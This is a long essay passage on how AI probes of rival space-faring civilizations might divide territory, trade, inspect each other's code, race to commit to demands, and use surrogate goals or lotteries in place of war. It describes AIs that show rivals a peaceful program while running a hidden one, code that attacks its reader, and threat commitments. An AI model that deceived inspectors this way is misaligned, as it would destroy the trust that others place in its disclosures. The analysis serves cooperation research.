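Dividing systems by strength always gives a split inside Fearon's range, but the two sides have to agree on how strong each one is. It also encourages an arms race, since a side gains another system for each percentage point it adds to its odds of winning. Drawing the line by first arrival avoids both problems and may still roughly follow strength, because the side that came first has had longer to build. It fails when a late arrival is much stronger than the civilization already there.

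### What the two sides could trade

Dividing the systems by number wastes value if A and B want different things. Suppose 50 systems are rich in metal and the other 50 have bright stars. A builds machines, so it values a metal-rich system at 1.5 and a bright one at 0.5. B runs computers, so it values them the other way round. If both take 25 of each kind, each gets a total value of 50. If A takes all the metal-rich systems and B takes all the bright ones, each gets 75.

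A and B might even share a star system, with A mining the asteroids and B collecting the light, though each would then be within easy reach of the other's weapons. Private information is a problem here too, because B could pretend to want the metal and demand payment for giving it up.

Sandberg expects distant civilizations to trade information or services, because shipping raw materials would use up more wealth than it created. Accelerating one kilogram to half of lightspeed takes about 1.4×10¹⁶ joules, the energy released by fusing 22 kilograms of hydrogen, and the cargo still has to slow down at its destination. Moving the same kilogram across a planetary system at 10 kilometres per second takes about 280 million times less energy. Two probes at the same star could therefore trade ore, but civilizations in different galaxies would have little reason to.

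A seller can send a factory design at lightspeed and still keep it. But a buyer can't judge the design without seeing it, and the seller can't take it back afterwards. Sandberg notes that deals are especially difficult when distance prevents the two sides from acting at the same time. The two sides could exchange information in small pieces, as in Schelling's solution for donors. In *Xenology* (1979), Freitas recommends that each side send at about the same rate, slowly enough for the other to check whether the material could harm it.

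If both civilizations have already invented everything that physics allows, designs are worth nothing to them. They could still trade observations, such as a warning about a third civilization on B's far side, or services, such as the right to cross each other's territory.

### A successor with both sides' goals

Two AIs could go further and combine their goals. *Values handshakes*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, quotes a scenario by the blogger Scott Alexander in which a human-made AI wants paperclips and an AI from Andromeda wants thumbtacks. If both agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war, they could replace themselves with one AI that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The merged AI would use each resource for the product it suited best and would face any third civilization as a single power. A complete merger would also remove the need to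 guard a border.

The agreement would have to define "60–40 mix" carefully. Suppose the successor values a paperclip at 0.6 and a thumbtack at 0.4, and each takes the same amount of metal. It will make only paperclips, because paperclips give it more value for the same metal. To get both products, the two AIs would have to fix the share of metal for each, or design the successor to value each additional paperclip less than the last.

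Oesterheld argues that to obtain all the gains from trade, everyone should maximize the same impartially weighted sum of the participants' goals. He is writing about civilizations in different parts of a multiverse, but the principle also applies to a merger. It works well when different resources suit different goals, for example when metal is more useful for one civilization's goals and starlight for the other's. When they don't, a small change in the weights can decide who gets everything.

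A merger also requires more trust than a border. Each AI has to confirm that the other has rewritten itself, and neither can expect to recover its old goals if it was wrong. If two probes merge, their home civilizations stay as they were, so the rest of the border remains.

### Inspecting the rival's design

Schelling points out that the right to be sued benefits a corporation because it lets the corporation make binding promises. Without that power, useful deals can fail. For example, a kidnapper may want to free his victim, and the victim may sincerely promise to stay silent, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding. An AI might be able to make a binding promise by letting a rival read its program.

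Suppose A and B have each taken 50 systems, and each can respect the border or raid across it. If only one raids, it ends up with 60 and the other with 20. If both raid, each ends up with 30. In this prisoner's dilemma, raiding gives each side more whatever the other does, so without a binding promise both raid.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. Two civilizations could both submit a program that respects the border if the other program is identical and raids otherwise. The programs would then match, so each side would keep 50. If one side changed its program, the other side's program would raid, and the side that changed would get at most 30. The two programs therefore form a *program equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing its program alone.

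Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others did their worst. This helps when promises can't be enforced, but it doesn't determine the border. If the programs could also set the division, they could sustain 35–65 as easily as 50–50, so A and B would still need a focal point.

Two civilizations would almost certainly never write identical programs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* because they require identical programs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study one alternative in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, a program that respects the border only if it can prove that the other program will too. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two such programs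 both find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's, provided they can search through long enough proofs.

Another method is for a program to simulate the rival's program and copy what it would do. With a small probability, the program skips the simulation and respects the border, which stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If that probability is 1%, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 levels on average. With three players, each simulation can start almost two more on average, so the total grows out of control. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls this "a hydra of simulations". This problem could matter where three civilizations' borders meet. Even with two players, these simulation methods can't produce every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

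AI systems can already play simple games of this kind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that read their opponents' code and adapted to it. The models shared a programming language, which made this easier.

Inspection could also help prevent wars caused by hidden strength. Di Giovanni and Clifton describe a country that could prove its army was strong by admitting inspectors, who would also discover its weak point. It keeps them out, so its rival underestimates it and offers too little territory. The country rejects the offer, and they go to war. The country could safely admit inspectors if the rival's program had already bound itself not to exploit what they saw. Di Giovanni and Clifton call this conditional disclosure and prove that it can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure alone, including outcomes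 that waste nothing.

In the example of the dormant probes, B could reveal its reserve only to a program that would leave the reserve alone and give B 70 systems. B would gain, since it expects 50 from war. A would keep 30 if the reserve existed and could keep almost 90 if it didn't, so A's average would rise from about 70 to 75.

### Forged code and hostile code

All these methods depend on reading the program that actually controls the probe. A could show B a peaceful program while running another one, or run the peaceful program until a hidden component took over. Di Giovanni and Clifton treat this as one of the main practical obstacles. They also consider programs that cooperate in simulation and attack outside it. Their design hides from a program how many levels of simulation it is in, but a sophisticated AI might find other clues.

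Imperfect inspection can still be useful. In the raiding example, suppose B detects a raiding program with probability *q* and raids in return. A raider expects 30*q* + 60(1 − *q*) systems, compared with 50 for a side that respects the border, so raiding is the worse choice if *q* is more than one third. Duclaux and colleagues similarly found that more transparency led to more cooperation in their prisoner's dilemma experiments. But a civilization might give every probe the same forgery, and a forgery that fooled one inspector could fool the inspectors in thousands of galaxies.

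Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both AIs in a secure computer, where they can read each other's full code but can report only what each would do and disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the computer erases everything on it. This could protect both sides' secrets if they trust the hardware. But at a new border, A would have little reason to trust a computer that B had built. They could build one together from raw ore, but the more advanced side might still hide something in it that the other couldn't recognize.

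Simulation is also dangerous because the probe must run software written by a potential enemy. The program could exploit a flaw in the computer or try to manipulate whoever reads its output. Freitas considers a similar problem with a science fiction proposal for two crews to swap ships after first contact. Each crew would know how to sabotage the ship it was giving away. He advises quarantining contact ships, and anything they have taken aboard, far from home.

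A probe could run a rival's program on an isolated computer that reports only whether the program would respect the border. A one-bit answer leaves almost no room for an attack, but it may be false. Checking a proof of this is safer still, because the probe can read the rival's code without running it, but the proof requires an exact mathematical description of the rival's design. Di Giovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained AIs could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated, and two civilizations that have just met have had no chance to coordinate.

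A probe's code binds only the machines that run it, even when the code is genuine. If A's probe proves that it will respect a border, B still can't be sure that the probes following it will, because they may carry newer instructions. Unless A's home authorized the probe to promise more, B should count on the agreement only in the systems that this probe and its copies control.

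## Which commitments to make before the meeting

Two civilizations that can agree on a border still have to settle how much each will ask for, and a home civilization can decide before launch how firmly its probes will insist on their demands. Game theorists study such choices with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. Whoever swerves loses face, but if neither swerves they crash. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

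The dispute over 100 systems has the same structure. Suppose each side can either insist on 65 systems and fight if refused, or accept what the other leaves. If neither insists, they split the systems equally. As before, each side expects 30 from a war.

| | B is flexible | B insists on 65 |
|---|---|---|
| A is flexible | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 35, B gets 65 |
| A insists on 65 | A gets 65, B gets 35 | Each expects 30 from war |

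If only A makes itself unable to back down, it gains 15 systems, provided B learns of the commitment before choosing. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel gains nothing if the other driver doesn't see it, and if both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

### Two homes that have never heard of each other

Each civilization's home may write its probes' instructions before any light from the other arrives, so neither can see what the other has committed to. A's home could broadcast its demand at launch, and the message would reach B's front with the first light from A's expansion, long before the probes met. The broadcast would help A only if B's home had left its own probes free to adapt instead of binding them too.

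A home that doesn't know what its rivals chose has to estimate *q*, the share of them that have bound their probes to demand 65 systems. If it binds its own probes, it expects to get 30*q* + 65(1 − *q*) systems. If it leaves them flexible, it expects 35*q* + 50(1 − *q*). Binding is better whenever *q* is below 75%. But if every home estimates *q* at 70%, they all bind their probes, and every meeting ends in war.

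If the homes' guesses must be right on average, the share that insist settles at 75%, where insisting and not insisting do equally well. Each home then averages about 39 systems, and 56% of meetings end in war. Wars are rarer if they are more destructive. If a war ruins 80 systems instead of 40, each side expects only 10 from fighting, the share that insist falls to 37.5%, and 14% of meetings end in war. Newly arrived machines have built little that a war could ruin, so a home may think it risks little by making them insist.

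### The commitment races problem

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this temptation could drive intelligent agents to commit much too early. He is concerned with agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. They would all gain if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner.

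Which side counts as committing first depends on what each has learned when it commits, not on the date. If A binds its probes 200 million years before B does, but B hasn't heard of A when it binds its own, A gets no advantage from being earlier. A civilization that sees a rival's expansion before launching its own probes is in a weaker position, however long it has to think. It could refuse to decode the rival's broadcasts, but it would still know that the rival existed and could guess the rival's demands.

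Such guesses could extend the race to civilizations that have received no signal. An AI that reasons well about other AIs might conclude that most demand 65, and so have a reason to settle for 35. To avoid this, it might commit before it has thought much about rivals, and so before it can choose wisely. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. It would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to such threats.

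Kokotajlo described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", and he wasn't certain the problem was big. In 2020 he added that he considered it one of the most important things to think about.

### When both sides mean to be fair

Two sides can clash even if neither is greedy. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. Each uses a rule from bargaining theory to decide what counts as a fair share. When they meet many years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and they go to all-out war.

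For example, suppose A wants the metal in a planetary system and B wants its starlight. A can earn 5 points from the outer asteroids without reducing the 10 that B earns from the light. To earn more, A has to mine where B's collectors stand, and each extra point for A takes two from B, until A has 10 and B has nothing. If they fight, both get nothing. The best possible deals run from (0, 10) through (5, 10) to (10, 0), with A's points given first.

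The *Nash bargaining solution* is the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. Here that deal is (5, 10), with a product of 50. Any deal that gives A more than 5 has the form (*x*, 20 − 2*x*), and its product, *x*(20 − 2*x*), falls as *x* rises above 5.

The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Here that maximum is 10 for both sides, so they get equal amounts. Setting *x* = 20 − 2*x* gives *x* = 6⅔ points each.

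Theorists have defended both rules, and neither depends on the units each side uses to count its points. But A gets more under Kalai–Smorodinsky and B gets more under Nash. If A's probes refuse anything below 6.7 and B's refuse anything below 10, no deal satisfies both. The probes fight and both sides get nothing, although either rule would have given each side at least 5.

### Is there really a race?

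Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents might see this disaster coming and still be drawn into committing before they had worked out how to avoid it. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He responds that an AI can commit just by changing its code, can more easily prove that it has done so, and may have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. He adds that people do still fight, especially where there is no government. Two civilizations that have just met have no common government either.

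*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence, disputes the need to commit quickly. Each side can think for as long as it likes, provided it doesn't look at the other's commitment before making its own. If each expects the other to do the same, both should choose demands close to an even split.

The post adds graded penalties so that a small overlap between the demands does little harm. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each penalty reduces the other side's share and so triggers a further penalty, but the process stops when each side has 47%. Without the additional half-point penalty, a side would risk nothing by demanding 70% in case the other had asked for only 30%.

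The penalties grow quickly with the overlap. If both sides demand *D* percent, each ends up with 200 − 3*D* percent. Two demands of 60% leave each side with 20%, and two demands of 65% leave each with 5%. In the dispute over 100 systems, each side would do far better by fighting, which gives it an expected 30 systems.

The argument about time is stronger for expanding civilizations than for most agents. If two homes are a billion light-years apart and their fronts move at 0.5c, each home can keep revising its policy for 500 million years after launch and still send the update in time for the first meeting. It won't see the other's launch until 500 million years after that deadline, so its revisions can't be reactions to anything the rival has done. At 0.8c, each home has only 125 million years to revise its policy.

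The post's author began to retract the argument the next day, because a civilization might be unable to think about what to demand without imagining its rivals accurately enough to be influenced by them. The author then put the chance that the solution worked at 75%, and three days later reported a "potentially fatal flaw". A side could add an exception to its policy and give way to any rival that had committed before it could know about the exception. In the 100-system game, this side would get 35 instead of 30 against such a rival, and the exception could not have encouraged that rival to commit. But if everyone adds the exception, the agents that commit early without thinking get the most, and the race to commit first resumes. The author still thought that graded penalties might stop a small overlap from escalating.

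The post compares a fully committed agent to a rock with an ultimatum written on it, which describes a probe with a fixed demand quite well. A commenter proposed a different reason to expect fair outcomes, arguing that refusing the rock's ultimatum punishes whoever decided to make the rock. If civilizations generally refuse such probes, there is nothing to gain by building them. This could work between civilizations that have never met, but only if each correctly predicts how the others will behave. No civilization has any evidence about that before its first contact, so the problem remains open.

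### How to treat a rival that won't back down

The table compares four stances in the 100-system game. An adaptable rival is one that takes the best deal available against the probe's stance.

| Probe's stance | Against an adaptable rival | Against the same stance | Against a rival fixed on 65 | What the fixed rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt to the rival | 50 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| Demand 65 | 65 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
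| Hold a first-arrival line that gives each side 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Accept unfair offers 57% of the time | 50 | 50 | 33 | Just under 50 |

Adapting gives the best result against a rival that has already fixed its demand, but it also rewards rivals for fixing their demands. A probe that demands 65 does well only if few rivals demand the same.

A home that commits to the first-arrival line binds its probes to a rule instead of a number such as 65. Two homes that independently choose this rule make compatible demands even if they know nothing about each other, whereas two homes that each demand 65 do not. They may still disagree about whether arrival is enough for a claim, but only within a band along the border. A bigger weakness is that a late civilization gets little under this rule and may have bound its probes to demand more.

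A home could also instruct its probes to ignore threats. If a rival knows that a threat won't change what a probe does, it has no reason to make one. The probe can still be harmed if the rival committed to the threat before learning this. The probe also has to recognize threats, and Baumann thinks it is quite difficult to tell them from mutually beneficial trade (*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*). A probe that says "leave this system or we will fire" may regard this as defending its border while the rival regards it as extortion, so if both ignore threats, neither will leave.

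*Reciprocity* means cooperating only with those who cooperate. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that do this by proving facts about each other's code. Like the other programs that read a rival's code, they can prevent raids across an agreed border but can't determine where that border should be. In the dispute over metal and starlight, each side would see the other's demand as a refusal to cooperate.

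Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposes that an agent should accept less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than its own fair share. In his example, a fair deal gives each side 12 and failure to agree gives each 8. He would refuse a deal that gave him 11 and the other side 13, because it would reward the other side for claiming that this was fair. He would accept 10 for himself and 11 for the other side, because the other side would have done better by agreeing to 12 each.

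In a later version of the rule, the probe accepts unfair offers at random, only some of the time. Suppose a fair split of 10 is 5 each, but the rival offers 4 and keeps 6. If the probe accepts 80% of the time, the rival averages 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, slightly less than the 5 it would get from a fair split. The probe averages 3.2, compared with nothing if it always refused. Any acceptance rate below five sixths leaves the rival worse off than if it had made a fair offer. If the rival keeps 9, the rate has to be below five ninths.

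A refusal at the border can mean war, which changes the calculation. A rival that demands 65 gets 30 even if the probe refuses, so the probe can accept with probability *p* only if

65*p* + 30(1 − *p*) < 50

This requires *p* to be below about 57%. The rule therefore leads to war in at least 43% of meetings with such rivals. Against a rival that can't change its demand, the probe averages about 33 systems, 2 fewer than if it always gave in and 3 more than if it always fought. If the rival can still bargain, the two could avoid war by leaving 16 systems empty, with the probe taking 35 and the rival 49. The rival would again get less than it would have from an equal split.

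The rule also needs an estimate of what the rival gains. If the probe underestimates that gain, it accepts too often and makes unfair offers profitable.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested another compromise, in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. In the dispute over metal and starlight, B thinks A deserves 5 and A thinks B deserves 6.7, so they end up at (5, 6.7). They waste some starlight, but both do much better than they would by fighting. Another commenter objected that either side could claim the other deserves less, which would cut the other's share without reducing its own. Yudkowsky's rule prevents this by making a side's payoff fall as its claims become more self-serving.

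### Limiting the damage when commitments clash

A civilization could give its commitments a waiting period before they become binding. If two sides discovered during that period that their commitments clashed, they could still withdraw. Probes a few light-hours apart could compare commitments within days, but civilizations whose homes are a billion light-years apart would need to wait more than a billion years. The two sides would also need a rule for who withdraws. It could be the side that committed later, but neither side could easily prove when it committed.

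The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, raised a further problem in its April 2026 research agenda. A side known to withdraw whenever demands clash gives its rival a reason to demand more, so each side may prefer a commitment it can't reverse. In the agenda's example, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done.

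#### Surrogate goals

Baumann developed an idea of Oesterheld's that makes threats less harmful without making them less effective. In his example, Alice wants to survive, and Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She adopts a *surrogate goal* by changing her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice pays as often as she would have before, but if she refuses, Bob makes the sphere and doesn't kill her.

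A home could do the same for its settlements. If rivals threaten settlements 100 times and its probes refuse to give way 10 times, the home loses 10 settlements. With a surrogate goal that works, the rivals make 10 spheres instead, and the probes still give way in the other 90 cases.

The surrogate has to be about as attractive to threaten as the real target. Rivals will make more threats if making a sphere takes much less effort than destroying a settlement, and they will keep threatening settlements if it takes more. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the surrogate threat slightly easier to carry out, to give rivals a reason to switch. The right balance may be hard to find because the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other, as Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. For example, a rival with plenty of platinum would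 find spheres easier to make than a rival with little.

The rival also has to believe that the goal is real. If it doesn't, it will threaten the settlement as before, and the home is no worse off than without the surrogate. But once Alice has changed her goals, she has a reason to hide her new weakness, so Baumann thinks it would be easier to announce the change before making it.

Surrogate goals help against threats to destroy something, but not against a rival that wants the territory itself. Researchers are already trying surrogate goals in bargaining agents built on language models (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026, *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*).

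#### Replacing a war with a lottery

A surrogate goal is one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how a conflict is carried out that leaves no side worse off, however the bargaining would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduce the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country has a representative decide whether to claim the desert or give it up, and whether to send an army or only the country's leader. If both claim it, they fight a devastating war if they sent armies, but nobody gets hurt if they sent only their leaders. Both would still normally send armies, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one.

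The countries can avoid war by instructing their representatives not to use an army and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as the war. The new game then has the same structure as the old one, so the representatives should make the same claims. But whenever they would have started a war, they now have a harmless quarrel instead. Each country's instructions apply only if the other country has given matching ones.

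Two homes could use their probes as the representatives, instructing them to bargain exactly as they otherwise would but draw lots instead of fighting. In the 100-system game, the winner of the draw might get 70 systems and the loser 30, which is enough to keep the loser from fighting. Each side then averages 50 systems from a clash instead of 30, and all the other outcomes stay the same. If each side insists on 65 in 75% of meetings, as in the earlier calculation, its overall average rises from about 39 systems to 50.

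The homes could also try to estimate how their probes would do on average and agree on something better. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this takes a forecast of the bargaining, which the homes may be unable to make. If the homes replace only the war, they don't need that forecast, but they still need a rough idea of who would win. If a war would ruin 40 of 100 systems, a side with a chance *p* of winning expects 60*p* systems from fighting. An even draw for all 100 gives it 50 on average, so it prefers the draw as long as *p* is below 83%. A side with a higher chance of winning would need better odds in the draw.

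The probes must bargain as if the draw were a war. A probe that valued the draw at its true value of 50 would never accept 35, so it would insist every time. Insisting does no harm if the rival also draws lots, but it leads to more wars with rivals that don't.

The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that two AIs could simulate a war instead of fighting it, and honour the result. This would reflect their relative strength better than an even draw, but only if they revealed their weapons or agreed on how to estimate them. The Center cites single combat and *counting coup*, in which a warrior touches an enemy instead of killing him, as possible historical precedents.

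Some agreements of this kind may not require either side to read the other's code. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises that each side can check afterwards by watching what the other does, such as disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. Probes at the same star could watch each other's visible machines, but not hidden weapons.

#### Renegotiation

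Two sides can also keep their original demands and renegotiate only after those demands clash. In an example from the Center, one AI demands 50% of the control over a future AI's values, while another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each adds a clause under which they will fight without the device if their demands clash. The clause applies only if the other AI has a similar one. This rules out the worst result without either AI lowering its demand.

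The two sides might still disagree about the replacement. For instance, A might offer a lottery with even odds while B wants odds of 60 to 40. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives conditions under which both sides would want to use the same replacement, which leaves each no worse off than if it had given in completely. When both sides demand 65, each would get at least the 35 it would have had by giving in. If a side never offers its rival more than that, the rival gains nothing by causing a clash. The two probes could take 35 systems each and leave 30 empty. This wastes more than a lottery does, but 35 systems is better than the 30 each side could expect from war, and much better than the 10 it could expect from a more destructive war.

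The proof assumes that the sides commit independently, which fits two homes that have never heard of each other. It also assumes that each can check how the other would have behaved under different commitments, which would be much harder for probes that have just met. Finally, it makes assumptions about how each side thinks a rival that refuses renegotiation will behave. The Center lists all three as open problems.

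### How early choices could rule these methods out

The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it isn't certain they will. One danger is a crude commitment made too early. A probe instructed to "fight if refused 65" can't replace the war with a lottery. If its home had added "unless the rival will draw lots on the same terms", the probe could still insist on 65 and, if refused, draw lots instead of fighting.

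A second danger is that a side will raise its demands because it expects the safeguard to protect it. A rival that foresees this may refuse to take part. The Center is considering two requirements. *Participation independence* requires a side to demand what it would have demanded if the rival had refused the safeguard. *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the rival would refuse. Suppose a home expects most rivals to draw lots and so has its probes demand 60 systems from every rival, including one that refuses. If it had known beforehand that this rival would refuse, it would have demanded only 50. The home satisfies the first requirement but not the second, and its higher demand makes war with this rival more likely.

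The Center thinks surrogate goals might work only if a home adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment, though this remains uncertain. A home that chooses its demands first may ask for more because it expects the threats they may provoke to be harmless. If it adopts the surrogate goal first, it already cares about those threats when it chooses its demands.

Rules meant to keep an AI safe could have the same effect. The Center imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have allowed an exception for surrogate goals when the AI could not reach any human.

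Under the agenda, the Center plans to test whether current AI models recommend commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, study when each side would want to use such improvements, and prepare for AI systems that can do this research. In April 2026, it found that models were mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even when given a lot of background. By its *Summer Update 2026*, it had published a brief report on its first tests. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes the next steps and what would count as a clear failure.

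A home civilization that forbids its probes to change their goals without permission would create the same problem as the developers the Center imagines, because most settlements behind a fast expansion front could never ask for that permission.

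## Whether a probe should be authorized to negotiate

A settlement that can't ask home for permission to change its goals can't ask for permission to sign a treaty either, so the home civilization has to decide before launch what its probes may promise. A probe's *mandate* defines which promises it may make and whom they bind. A probe with a narrow mandate can do little more than watch, while one with a broad mandate could sign away territory that belongs to its whole civilization.

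Colonial powers faced a similar problem. In July 1898 Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand reached Fashoda, a ruined fort on the White Nile, with about 130 men and orders to make the area a French protectorate. On 19 September Sir Herbert Kitchener arrived with 1,500 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers and claimed the place for Egypt. Marchand let Kitchener raise the Egyptian flag at some distance from the French one, on condition that this didn't settle who owned Fashoda, and both waited for instructions.

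Back in Britain and France, the public was outraged, and the Royal Navy mobilized its reserves. France was weaker at sea and wanted British friendship against Germany, so on 3 November it ordered Marchand to leave. The following March, the two governments agreed to divide the region along the watershed between the Nile and the Congo. The commanders at Fashoda had kept the peace without any power to settle the dispute, but they only had to do so for 45 days. A probe a million light-years from home would wait about two million years for an answer.

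### Six mandates, from least to most

The narrowest mandate is to stay silent and withdraw. It avoids a local fight and gives the rival no promises to exploit. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) suggests that a probe might hide Earth's location from a potentially hostile civilization by disguising the direction it came from. Expanding civilizations have less to hide, because the light from their expansion usually arrives before their probes do. A hostile rival that knew about the mandate could take all 100 systems in the earlier example by sending one unarmed machine to each. It could also follow a retreating probe to the nearest settlement.

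A probe with a mandate to observe and report stays and sends what it learns to the settlements behind it. A settlement ten light-years away can start preparing ten years later. Hein and Baxter add that a record of the encounter could help train other AIs to deal with the same rival. The probe may learn more if it seems simpler than it is. *On Protocols for Activities Following Discovery of an ETI Probe* (2026), which discusses how humanity should treat an alien visitor, points out that an intelligent machine can easily pretend to be unintelligent. But a rival that sees through the act can stage events for the probe to report, such as a false show of weakness. It can also trace the probe's transmissions to locate the receivers.

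A third mandate lets the probe send a fixed message, such as "We keep every system we reached first, and we never fire first." All probes can then make the same statement. Otherwise, as the former American diplomat Michaud writes in *Ten Decisions That Could Shake the World*, an alien civilization might hear from humans who want to exchange science, others who want to convert it and others who plan to exterminate it, and would not know whom to believe. Korhonen notes that a message could be a lure meant to expose aggressive civilizations, so it might also make a hostile rival hesitate.

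*Interstellar Exploration System* (2019), a contact protocol on a personal blog, has a probe start with one-way messages, then move to delayed exchanges and finally to real-time conversation, because a one-way message may seem less threatening than an immediate attempt at conversation. But the protocol is for meeting a people without spaceflight, and a rival deciding within hours whether to strike may not wait for the later stages. A hostile rival could also record the message and replay it to pose as a friendly probe. Another probe would have to ask a question that only a genuine probe could answer to expose the impostor, and a probe limited to a fixed message can neither ask nor answer such a question.

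The fourth mandate allows a local truce that lapses unless both sides renew it. In the earlier game with weak defence, a probe that estimates a 50% chance that its rival will hold back should strike. If an exchange of promises raises that estimate to 70%, the probe should hold back, because doing so is then worth 7 points and striking is worth 6.5.

A hostile rival could use the truce to build weapons. Suppose the two sides start level, but the probe's machines double every ten years and the rival's every nine. The rival will have 8% more machines after ten years and 2.2 times as many after a century, so a short truce limits how far the probe can fall behind. But a fixed end date tempts each side to attack just before it. The two could instead agree every year to extend the truce to ten years from that date, so that a side that stops renewing gives nine years' notice, although a rival could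 still break the agreement without warning. The truce is most useful if it lasts until both sides have dispersed their machines and hidden some dormant copies, and so have less need to trust each other.

With the fifth mandate, a probe can bind all its fellow probes nearby. Two sides could then trade metal-rich systems for bright ones across a whole cluster. News of the deal takes ten years to reach a probe ten light-years away, which may have promised something else in the meantime. The greater danger is that a rival needs to deceive only one probe. If 100 probes each have this power and a rival has a 1% chance of deceiving any one of them, the chance that it can deceive at least one is

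1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

If a treaty needs the consent of three of five particular probes, the chance falls to about one in 100,000. But this assumes the probes make mistakes independently, and probes with the same design may not.

The broadest mandate lets one probe bind its whole civilization. Two probes with this mandate could set a single border everywhere, or agree to merge the two civilizations. But the probe's home civilization might reject the treaty, and most of the rival's settlements would never find out, because cosmic expansion would keep messages from reaching them.

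A hostile rival could also negotiate in thousands of galaxies at once and hold the civilization to the worst treaty any of its probes signed. Suppose probes vary in bargaining ability, and each is equally likely to secure any number of systems from 40 to 60 out of 100. The average is 50, but the worst result among 4,000 probes will almost certainly be very close to 40. *Interstellar Diplomacy* (Gertz, 2023) describes a similar danger on Earth, where one country could answer an alien signal alone and so commit all of humanity and its descendants.

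### What only the probe can work out

A probe's home civilization can't list every useful agreement before launch. In Murray Leinster's 1945 story "First Contact", a human exploration ship and an alien one meet in the Crab Nebula. Both crews would like to trade, but each fears that the other will follow it home and attack. Neither ship can safely leave, and neither captain wants to risk firing first. A human and an alien crew member become friends, but the alien still believes they must kill each other.

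The solution is to swap ships. Each crew disables its own tracking equipment, removes everything that could reveal where it came from, and flies home in the other's vessel. The human captain and Tommy Dort board the alien ship and threaten to blow up their spacesuits' power packs unless the aliens agree. The aliens start behaving strangely. They are laughing, because their own people have just made the same proposal and threat aboard the human ship.

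A standing order for first contact is unlikely to have included exchanging ships with the other side. Leinster's captains could agree to it because they had the authority to improvise and knew things that nobody at home did, such as how evenly matched the ships were. Leinster also made the problem easier by giving the crews much in common, including a taste for dirty jokes. His solution would suit expanding civilizations badly, since their homes are hard to hide. A self-copying probe would also lose little by giving away one ship, but it would reveal the design of every other ship like it to the rival.

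Letting probes talk could avoid the long delays of radio communication. Hein and Baxter trace the idea of an AI envoy to Bracewell, who proposed in 1960 that a probe near another civilization could hold a conversation that would take millennia by radio. *Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes* (2022) adds that such a probe could learn the local languages and warn its makers of danger.

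Bracewell expected the probe to use political judgement. It might choose one competent organization to speak through, such as NASA on Earth, to avoid stirring up rivalry between local groups. A probe at a border would similarly have to find out which of the machines it met could make promises, and for whom. Its home civilization couldn't know this in advance, because it depends on how the rival organizes itself.

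### How a rival could exploit the probe's authority

A negotiator far from home depends on others for news. At Fashoda, the British gave newspapers to the French about the Dreyfus affair, a scandal that had thrown French politics into chaos, and warned that Paris was in no condition to support them. The news was accurate, but the British had chosen it to weaken Marchand's resolve. A rival could likewise tell a probe that its home had collapsed or that other probes had surrendered. Cryptographic signatures would let the probe detect a forged order from home, but they would not protect it from a true report chosen to influence it.

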